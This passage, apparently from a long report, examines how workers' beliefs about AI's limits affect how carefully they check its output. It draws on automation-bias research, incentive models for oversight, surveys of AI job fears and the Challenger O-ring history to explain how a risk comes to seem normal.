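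Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome it. The review found much the same for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, which leads people to miss problems the aid fails to flag and to follow the aid when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

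A plain warning such as "this tool makes up policy clauses" therefore seems like weak protection, because people can remember it and still not pay full attention to the fortieth letter they read that day.

Newer studies of AI find the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favorably.

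Giving people another AI to help them check an AI's answers may not solve the problem. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for judging whether an AI's answer was true. When the help came from a language model, participants accepted answers more often and were worse at detecting errors. The study suggests that people may accept an easy answer when checking it is hard.

People who check AI less are not always complacent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and more experienced users do so more often. The experienced users may have grown careless or learned which jobs the tool does well. The tool also improved as they gained experience, so checking it less often may be appropriate to the risk.

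### Why better AI makes checking hard to reward

Even someone with an accurate picture of the AI can lose the incentive to check it. Suppose that reading a letter carefully catches any mistake but takes effort that the claims handler values at $1, and that the insurer pays her a bonus for each letter that goes out correct. If the tool makes a mistake in one letter in five, careful reading raises her chance of earning the bonus by 20 percentage points, so a bonus of $5 is enough to make her read carefully. If the tool makes a mistake in one letter in 100, the bonus has to be $100 per letter.

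Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox." Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a company might rationally respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. An insurer that kept an old model to keep its staff engaged would also leave them with an outdated idea of AI.

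*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If the AI makes a mistake with probability p, a payment that rises linearly with accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/p to maintain any given level of effort. More elaborate payment rules may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The same proof covers random spot checks, since a check of a careless worker's letter will nearly always find it correct because the AI nearly always got it right.

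Their solution is to plant mistakes. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, ρ, and pays a bonus b for each one that the worker corrects. The worker then chooses the effort e at which

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to her, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching a mistake, and c′(e) is what that extra effort costs her. The AI's own error rate does not appear. In the letters example, the insurer could plant a mistake in one letter in 20 and pay $20 for each one she finds. This makes careful reading worth $1 a letter to her, however good the tool becomes, and costs the insurer about $1 a letter. It works only if she cannot tell planted mistakes from real ones, and if nobody sends a planted one to a customer.

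These are models of people who care only about pay and effort. Many workers also take pride in their work or fear an angry call, and would read the letters for less pay than the models imply. Wharton's summary argues that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but the models do not measure how much those norms help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants in which a redesigned incentive scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI, though it warns that badly designed incentives can distort behavior. Changing how people are paid may therefore help where telling them to be careful has not.

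Planting mistakes for staff to find would not make them more alert to new capabilities. A claims handler who earns $20 for each mistake she finds in a letter has no more reason than before to test the tool on a medical file, and perhaps less time to do it. The insurer could also pay staff for showing that the tool can do a task on the list of those it cannot do. That bonus might have to be large to persuade someone who fears being replaced.

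### When the AI becomes an "employee"

The way a company describes its AI can also change how carefully people check it. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said their organization already listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

The researchers then invited the managers to review five documents containing deliberate errors, with 20 minutes for the whole set. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates this part to January 2026. All the managers received the same documents, but a random third read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that they came from Alex, a human employee.

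Calling the drafts the work of an AI employee rather than the output of a tool made no statistically significant difference to error catching across all 813 managers in the analysis. Among managers whose organizations already listed AI on their org charts, it cut the error-catching score by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors.

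These managers' requests for an additional review also rose from 50% to about 72%, although they lost money by requesting one they did not need. When they divided responsibility for the documents, they assigned about nine percentage points less to themselves and eight more to the AI. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Some of the responsibility therefore shifts to a technology that cannot be disciplined or otherwise bear the consequences.

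The drop did not appear when the drafter was a human employee, so supervising someone else's work does not explain it. The result is preliminary, however. If 23% of the analysed managers worked at firms that put AI on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each description. These firms also differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size. The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and six months of apparently acceptable work is a reason to check less.

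If the finding holds, it supports one common kind of reassurance. When leaders call AI "only a tool," they tell workers that it is not a rival and that workers are responsible for catching its mistakes. In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a tool were keen to adopt it and not unusually worried about their jobs. Managers whose leaders presented it as a teammate or employee were also keen, but more worried. Nobody randomly assigned leaders to present AI in these ways, so the survey is weak evidence that the presentation caused the difference.

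### How long a belief in limits keeps people checking

Qi and Wang built a model that shows both what a low opinion of AI protects and what it costs. In the model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time t reviewing the result. The project succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−αs − t),

where s is the scale of the AI and α is how well that scale translates into success on this kind of work. Longer reviews rescue more failed attempts but leave time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and picks the review time that would produce the most successes if the guess were right.

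For example, suppose a claims handler works 40 hours a week and takes an hour to set up each medical file. In the model, without help from the AI, she spends about 69 minutes on each file after setting it up and completes 12.7 files successfully a week. The table shows her weekly successes with AI for three beliefs about how often the AI succeeds.

| True success rate of the AI | Accurate belief | Believes it never succeeds | Believes it succeeds at least half the time |
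|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.4 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| 90% | 36.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

When the AI succeeds 30% of the time, a worker who believes it never succeeds loses about one file a week. Overestimating it is worse, because a worker who thinks it succeeds at least half the time stops reviewing altogether and does worse than she would without AI. Qi and Wang show that when workers overestimate the AI enough, improving it can lower output over some range, because workers cut their effort faster than the AI improves.

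While the AI is weak, a manager who exaggerates its limits does little harm and may prevent a lot. As the AI improves, believing the exaggeration does more harm. When the AI succeeds 90% of the time, a handler who still trusts nothing it produces completes half as many files as she could.

The employer may want her to stay skeptical longer than she would choose. In the model, the firm, not the worker, pays for each use of the AI, so it prefers fewer projects with more review. If she somewhat underestimates the AI, her choices can be closer to what the firm wants. The model also treats a failed project as worth nothing, whereas a wrongly denied claim can do real damage, which would justify more review at every level of ability. Qi and Wang did not test the model on workers.

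In the annotation experiment, people with less favorable attitudes toward AI corrected more of its mistakes, which offers some support for the idea that a low opinion of AI keeps people checking it. But participants already held these attitudes before the experiment, so people who dislike AI may simply be more careful readers. The simulator experiments and the 2010 review suggest that a low opinion of AI would not fully prevent lapses in checking, especially when people are busy.

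It may also be brief, because checking a tool's work gives evidence of how good it is. Suppose the claims handler spends $2 worth of time reading each letter carefully and thinks a mistake costs $40 if it reaches a customer. Careful reading is then worthwhile as long as she expects mistakes in more than 5% of letters. She starts out expecting them in 20%, as firmly as if she had already checked 20 letters and found mistakes in four. The insurer then installs a model that makes mistakes in 1% of letters.

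Under the weighted-average rule, her estimate falls below 5% after about 75 letters. At five letters a day, she reaches that point in three weeks and then has no reason to keep reading carefully. If she updates at half the prescribed speed, as people did in the laboratory, she needs about 440 letters, or four months. She will get there sooner if she misses some mistakes, because she will count those letters as good.

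Stopping is reasonable if she is right about the $40. But if a mistake costs the insurer $1,000, reading each letter carefully is still worth $10 at a 1% error rate, and the insurer would want her to continue. By then, what her manager said in 2024 no longer gives her a reason to read the letters, though it can still keep her from trying the medical files.

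## Whether regular use makes workers more alert

By 2026 the claims handler has used her AI tool nearly every working day for two years. The suspected chain depends on her still believing what her manager told her at the start, but using the tool so much may have changed her mind, even if it has also made her read the letters less carefully. Several surveys suggest that people who use AI a lot come to feel more exposed to it, so a reassurance that leads someone to adopt AI could eventually stop reassuring them. However, these surveys measure how much workers fear for their jobs, and a worker can be afraid without watching closely what AI can do.

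### Do users talk themselves out of worry?

Ford analysed the answers of 5,145 workers in the December 2022 Pew survey. Of these workers, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. This gap does not prove that workers were fooling themselves, because AI may affect some jobs far more than others. Ford therefore asked whether the gap was smaller or larger among people who used AI heavily.

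Three possible explanations for the gap predicted different effects of regular use. If the danger to their own jobs seems remote to people until they have seen AI at work, heavy users should apply their general concern to themselves more often than light users do. If users reassure themselves by focusing on AI's limits, heavy users should apply that concern to themselves less often, because they have seen more of its failures. If people tend to think that bad things happen to others, use should make no difference.

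Ford estimated the equation

personal = θ · general + λ · heavy + δ · (general × heavy) + other traits,

where "personal" and "general" equal 1 for a worker who expects a major impact on herself or on workers generally, and "heavy" equals 1 for a heavy user. For light users, θ is how much more likely a worker is to expect a major impact on herself if she expects one on workers generally. Heavy use adds δ to that figure. Self-reassurance would make δ negative.

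Of the workers who did not expect AI to have a major impact on workers generally, only about 9% expected one on themselves, whether they used AI heavily or not. Among those who did expect a general impact, the share was 40 percentage points higher for light users (θ = 0.40) and 50 points higher for heavy users. This 10-point difference (δ = 0.10) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ford reweighted the light users so that their ages, incomes, industries and other recorded traits matched those of the heavy users. The result shows an effect of heavy use only if the two groups do not differ in an unrecorded trait that affects how personally people take the news about AI. That assumption cannot be tested with these data.

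Heavy users may, for example, have had jobs more exposed to AI. Ford replies that heavy use made no difference to concern among workers who did not expect AI to have a major impact on workers generally, whereas greater exposure should have raised their concern too. This reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks AI will not matter much to anyone has little reason to think it will matter to her, whatever her job. Ford concedes that exposure might raise concern only among people who already expect AI to change a lot, and that the survey's industry categories are too broad to rule this out.

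A larger problem is that heavy use was self-reported. Pew asked people how often they interacted with AI, "just your impression," and Ford's heavy users were those who answered several times a day or more. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reported on the same survey, which also tested whether people could spot AI in everyday products such as spam filters, fitness trackers and shopping recommendations. Of those who got all six questions right, 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who got no more than two right. Two people with the same kind of phone and email account could therefore give different answers because only one knew that a spam filter uses AI.

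Later answers to the same question support this reading. The share of Americans who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day fell from 27% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026), even though ChatGPT was gaining users. In February 2026 the share was 36%, but only 16% used a chatbot that often.

Ford's result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that users reassure themselves. Few people in 2022 had used an AI that could plausibly do their work, so few could have tried one and concluded that it could not. The question also covered only the size of AI's impact, not whether it would be good or bad, so a worker who expected AI to double her output and her pay would count as concerned.

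### Fear rises with hours of use

Hartley and colleagues avoided both problems by asking workers about generative AI at work and about losing their jobs to it. They surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who did not.

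Many workers were much calmer than these averages suggest. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5%, so the rest must have given much higher figures. The estimate for non-users comes from March 2026 alone, because the earlier waves did not ask non-users this question.

The finding about hours of use is more reliable because it compares users with one another. It held within broad groups of occupations and after adjustment for age, gender, race and education. But the effect is modest. Ten more hours of use a week went with a difference of about three points, which would hardly make a relaxed worker frightened, and the median user spent five hours a week with AI.

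Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided users into a more fearful and a less fearful half. The more fearful half was more likely to use AI for programming (17% versus 13%) and designing technology (19% versus 13%), and less likely to use it for writing (34% versus 49%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI to draft text feel it speeding up their own work, while people who watch it write a program see it doing something central to their occupation.

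If that is right, the claims handler may have learned very little about the risk to her own job from two years of using the tool for letters. She is a regular user by any count of days or hours, but she has used it only for the kind of task associated with less fear. A colleague who had spent one afternoon giving it old medical files might know more about what it could do to their jobs.

However, the comparison of tasks does not adjust for occupation. Programmers may be afraid because they read about layoffs at software companies, rather than because of anything they saw AI do. It also did not identify which tasks were central to each person's job, as writing is for a copywriter.

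Hartley and colleagues also checked whether the fears matched what was happening to jobs. In occupations where they predicted AI adoption to be ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by about 2.7% relative to other occupations. This difference could be due to chance, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than about 8%. One version of the analysis found a significant fall of 11%, using a measure of exposure that Anthropic built largely from how people use AI. Hartley and colleagues distrust that measure because firms already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI more.

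The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in late 2025, so they cannot show whether workers were right to be afraid in 2026. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are correctly predicting losses that have not happened yet or misreading their own experience. If workers are misreading it, regular use has made them more worried but not better informed.

### What respect and care change

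Unlike the other surveys, Gallup's panel questioned the same workers repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think it very likely that technology would eliminate their jobs within five years. Only 3% to 4% of workers overall thought this. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that the gap between frequent and occasional users was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

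Following the same people made it possible to compare each worker with herself over time, so a gloomy personality cannot explain the results. Other changes still could, because if a company announces a reorganization and orders everyone to use AI in the same month, use and fear will rise together even if neither causes the other. Worry may also lead some people to take up AI, as it seems to have done for the Japanese workers who became more willing to use it after raising their forecasts of job replacement.

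Gallup also found that in organizations that have adopted AI, 23% of employees thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their jobs within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. Most workers do not decide whether their employer adopts AI, so their own curiosity or anxiety is less likely to explain the difference. But companies that adopt AI may also be more likely to be reorganizing, which could explain it.

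Workers who used AI often were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, but this difference was much smaller among those who felt well treated. It was 6.8 points smaller among workers who gave the highest rating for being respected at work, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt their organization cared about their wellbeing. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), the working paper behind these findings, reports the second reduction as up to 9.0 points. Either figure is large, since only 19% of workers in early 2026 thought losing their job to AI was at least somewhat likely. Among people who seldom used AI, good management made little difference to this fear.

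Being respected does not change what the tool can do with a medical file, but respected workers may be less likely to be dismissed, because an employer that cares about its staff may retrain claims handlers when the tool takes over their files. In that case, the well-treated workers are right to be less afraid. They may also just feel safer than they are. To find out, researchers would have to check whether these workers were more likely to keep their jobs.

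Support of this kind also differs from telling people that AI is limited. If the claims handler's manager had said "we will find you other work here, whatever the tool learns to do," discovering that it can read files would have threatened her less. Instead, he said it could not do her job, which made the discovery seem unlikely. A worker who trusts her employer might even be more willing to report that the tool can now draft decisions, since she has less to lose by saying so. Gallup's results don't test this, because they show how afraid workers were, not what they had noticed about AI.

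Lowering fear could do harm if fear makes people prepare. When workers came to think that losing their jobs was at least somewhat likely, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another one, which is sensible if the threat is real. But they also became less engaged in their work (by 0.20 standard deviations) and more burned out, and a burned-out employee may not feel like experimenting with a new model.

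### When researchers decided who used AI

People generally choose how much to use AI, which makes it hard to tell how using it affects them. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided this problem in *Rage Against the Machine?* by assigning AI use at random. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They told about half to use ChatGPT, and the others worked without AI.

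People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect that technology would replace them or that they would lose out to someone with better technical skills, although the researchers had predicted that using it would make people more afraid of losing their jobs. Users were also more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity.

The average combined different results for women and men. Among women, 13% of those without AI expected to lose out to someone more skilled with technology, compared with 7% of those with AI. Among men, the share was 8% without AI and 10% with it. Some women may have found the tool easier than they expected. That would be a good reason to worry less about more skilled colleagues, but it would be little evidence about whether AI could replace them.

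The vast majority of users rated ChatGPT useful or very useful. They seem to have noticed that it helped them without concluding that it could replace them. When asked at the end what mattered most about AI's effects on work, they also wrote slightly more than the other group about its limitations and slightly less about job losses. This looks like the self-reassurance that Ford did not find, but the share of their answers devoted to limitations rose by only about 1.4 percentage points. The shift may also have been justified, because the ChatGPT of 2023 had serious limitations.

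Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause and effect than any of the surveys, but only for brief use. Participants typically spent 28 minutes on the whole study, including the questions. The tasks also weren't part of their own jobs, so the claims handler could use ChatGPT to improve an email about an office quarrel without learning whether it could settle a claim. Many participants had used ChatGPT before and may have learned less from another half hour with it, although the results were similar when frequent users were excluded.

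So the findings of Haslberger and colleagues do not contradict those of Hartley and colleagues or of Makridis. A short, helpful introduction to AI could leave people cheerful, even if a year of watching it take over task after task makes them nervous. The technology has also changed. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the experiment, notes that workers may see more risk to their jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. An experiment would have to assign people to use AI in their own jobs for months to show whether long use causes fear.

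### Why another survey finds calmer users

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, reports a survey of more than 1,500 American workers that seems to show the opposite. Workers who did not use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to their own careers, and 31 points more likely to call it a threat to jobs in general. EIG suggests that using AI may make its current limits more obvious and so work like exposure therapy.

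The surveys may disagree partly because they asked different questions. EIG asked people to choose whether AI was a threat to their career, an opportunity or roughly neutral. A programmer could choose "opportunity" and still think she has a 25% chance of losing her job to AI. EIG also counted anyone who used AI for personal tasks as a user, whereas the frequent users in Gallup's panel were compared with occasional users. Fear might fall when people first try AI and rise again once they depend on it, although the higher fear among workplace users in the surveys by Hartley and colleagues does not fully fit this pattern.

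Selection probably matters too, because if people who dislike AI avoid it, non-users will be more negative even if using AI never changes anyone's mind. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 60% of people who did not use chatbots gave a lack of interest as a major reason, and 45% said they did not trust chatbots to be accurate. EIG's own analysis also supports this, since a set of pessimistic beliefs, such as that good jobs are hard to find, explained more of the differences in people's worry than their use of AI did.

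Non-users who distrust chatbots may be in the same learning trap as the claims handler with her medical files. Two-thirds of non-users told Pew they were not too likely or not at all likely to try a chatbot in the next 12 months.

### Fear is a poor measure of vigilance

A worker's fear of losing her job depends on more than what she thinks AI can do. Roughly, she has to combine three chances:

P(job loss) = P(AI can do the work) × P(employer uses it, if it can) × P(she has to go, if it does)

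Suppose the claims handler thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do her work within two years. She puts the chance that the insurer would then use it at 50%, and the chance that she would be among those to go at 50%. Her estimate of losing her job is 10%. Then she tries the new model on some files and raises the first figure to 80%, but the insurer promises to retrain its handlers and she lowers the last one to 20%. Her estimate falls to 8%, even though her opinion of AI's abilities has doubled. (The formula leaves out employers who cut jobs before AI can do the work, which adds to her risk without telling her anything about capability.)

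Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year and were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. A survey that measured only fear would make them look complacent, even though they expected AI to do more. They may be too confident about their employers, and people who hand most of their work to Claude presumably like it. In the same survey of about 9,700 users, around 4% thought that Claude could already do their entire job, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*.

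Other people fear AI even though they have a low opinion of it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analysed interviews with Claude users and found that, among most of them, those whose work had sped up the most were also the most worried about losing it. But people whom AI had slowed down were worried too. Some artists and writers found it too rigid to help with their own work, yet feared that its spread would leave them with fewer jobs. They saw a threat in how other people might use AI, which they could do without believing that it does the work well. Interviewees were not always asked directly about speed or job loss, so Claude inferred the answers from what they mentioned, and some of those inferences may be wrong.

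The tasks people try with AI are a better sign of how alert they are to new capabilities than how afraid they are. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. Giving AI a harder task tests it, even if the user doesn't think of it as a test, so this is some evidence that experience can widen people's view of what AI can do.

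It is unclear how much experience contributed to the difference. People who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it, and those who signed up early may have been more adventurous from the start. An average across experienced users can also hide people who found one good use for AI in their first week and never looked for another. The claims handler, who has used AI for two years but only to write letters, would count as an experienced user.

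## How a risk comes to seem normal when nothing goes wrong

In two years with the tool, the claims handler has seen nothing go badly wrong. No customer has sued over a letter, and the insurer has laid nobody off. This record doesn't prove safety, but it is easy to mistake for proof, especially as more months pass without trouble. A well-documented case of this reasoning comes from NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on January 28, 1986, 73 seconds after launch.

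### What NASA came to accept

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Engineers did not expect the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded when it did.

In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommended a redesign, but Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before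 the next launch.

Engineers who took the recovered boosters apart after each flight kept finding damage, and officials kept finding reasons to accept it.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Officials did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings | Thiokol put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
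| January 1985 | Gas had passed several primary rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only if the ring sealed. Officials concluded that putty in the joint had hidden a faulty ring during the leak test before launch, and they relied on testing later joints at higher pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which was meant to shield the rings from the gas. On the joints near the rocket nozzles, 12% of flights had shown damage or leakage when the test pressure was 50 pounds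 per square inch, compared with 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Both NASA and Thiokol knew the test could contribute to the damage.

In December 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the file on the erosion problem while his team was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

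The night before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of only those flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. They would have seen one if they had included the undamaged flights. According to the Commission, heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest earlier flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the dividing line after the accident.

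### Why nobody had to break the rules

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term "normalization of deviance", at first thought NASA's waivers were violations, but then found that the agency's procedures allowed them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the managers whose decisions led to the disaster had followed the rules throughout.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch with the idea of an "amoral calculator," a manager who weighs the consequences of breaking a safety rule and knowingly breaks it. The managers Vaughan described were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. Each decision started from the one before, so once NASA had accepted some O-ring erosion, accepting a little more was a small step. Eventually the engineers who wanted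 to wait had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when those who wanted to go ahead should have had to prove that it was safe.

The Commission put more weight on poor communication. It found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring trouble, or that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to inform senior officials. Both explanations can be right, since managers who have come to see damage as normal have little reason to report it.

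An organization can come to treat a risk as normal while some of its own experts still fear it. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice president that the company risked losing a flight unless it immediately put a team on the seal problem. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but he told the Commission that he had not said so to "the right people."

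### How little a run of safe flights proves

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized how officials had interpreted the damage. The erosion on an earlier flight was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

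He also objected to treating earlier successes as evidence that the next flight would be safe. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, which sounds like support for the managers. But if the chance of a loss is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. This falls to 5%, a common cutoff for ruling a value out, when

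p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the record could not exclude, at 95% confidence, a risk of nearly 12% per flight, or more than one shuttle in nine.

The record of 24 safe flights was also almost useless for deciding whether the managers or the engineers were right. If the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as the managers said, 24 safe flights were practically certain. If it was 1 in 100, as the engineers said, the chance was still 79%. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row. To rule out any risk above 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 300,000, or a launch every day for 820 years. The shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

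Safe flights provide some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 10 per flight and a risk of 1 in 100 were equally likely should have been about 91% confident of the lower figure after 24 safe flights. But NASA had much better evidence than its count of safe returns. Feynman pointed out that a system with a substantial risk of failure will usually show troubles and near failures first, and the burned rings were among these signs.

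The same arithmetic applies to the insurer's two years without layoffs. If the chance of layoffs were equal every month, 24 months without any would not rule out a monthly chance of 12%, or a 78% chance of layoffs within a year. The claims handler may have other grounds for confidence, such as the insurer's finances or her manager's character, but two years without layoffs should not make her much more confident on their own.

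### When a near miss makes people bolder

NASA counted each shuttle flight with burned O-rings as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether other people would also treat a near miss as a success. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a fictional project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager about as highly after the narrow escape as after the clean success, while ratings after the failure differed significantly. Ratings like these give a manager who was lucky no more reason to change than one whose mission had no trouble.

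In a second set of experiments, participants directed a simulated Mars rover (Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Harvard Business Review, 2011). They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, so driving on carried a risk of about 38%. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms. About three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

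Part of the difference might be sensible, because surviving a storm is evidence that storms are less dangerous than forecast. Under the weighted-average rule, a 40% estimate given the weight of ten storms would fall to about 31% after three safe ones. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people who knew about the escapes felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If office workers react similarly, a survey that asks for the percentage chance of an AI mistake could miss the change, since workers could give the same number as before but worry less about it.

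Newswise describes another study, by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in 2011, in which even professional risk experts took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss, as did members of the public.

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

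In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who had read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read nothing or read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Reading about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

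The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. Dillon cites research on people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions.

Suppose the tool makes up a policy clause in one of the claims handler's letters, and she misses it, but the customer happens to withdraw the claim. Her team could remember this as a mistake that did no harm or as a lawsuit the insurer avoided by luck. The experiments suggest the second version would make the team more careful. Dillon notes that researchers do not yet know which version a group adopts when its members are split between the two.

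### Levees and shifting baselines

Feeling safe can also lead people to put more at risk. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defenses encourage building on floodplains, which researchers now call the *levee effect*. For example, if a flood damages all 100 houses on a floodplain once every ten years, the average is ten houses a year. A levee might reduce the floods to one every 100 years. But if people build during the dry years until there are 1,500 houses, the average rises to 15 a year, and a single flood damages all 1,500.

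Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf (2012) surveyed people in a new development in Stockton, California, behind levees that were supposed to hold back a once-in-a-century flood. Although 70% had a university degree, the residents did not understand their risk of flooding. Officially, they did not live on a floodplain, but a risk of 1% a year comes to 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Towns also build levees where they already want to expand, so levees do not cause all the development behind them.

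The levee effect resembles adopting AI because it seems safe, except that a levee does prevent most floods, while telling workers that AI cannot replace them changes only how they feel. The claims handler's habit of reading every letter is more like a levee. It catches mistakes, and it might make the insurer confident enough to send 15 times as many letters through the tool. If the reading then lapsed, as monitoring of automation often does, far more customers would get a bad letter than if the insurer had never trusted the check.

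People can also miss a slow change because they compare the present with the recent past. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues assumed the fish stocks at the start of their careers were normal and so overlooked the long decline. He called this *shifting baseline syndrome*.

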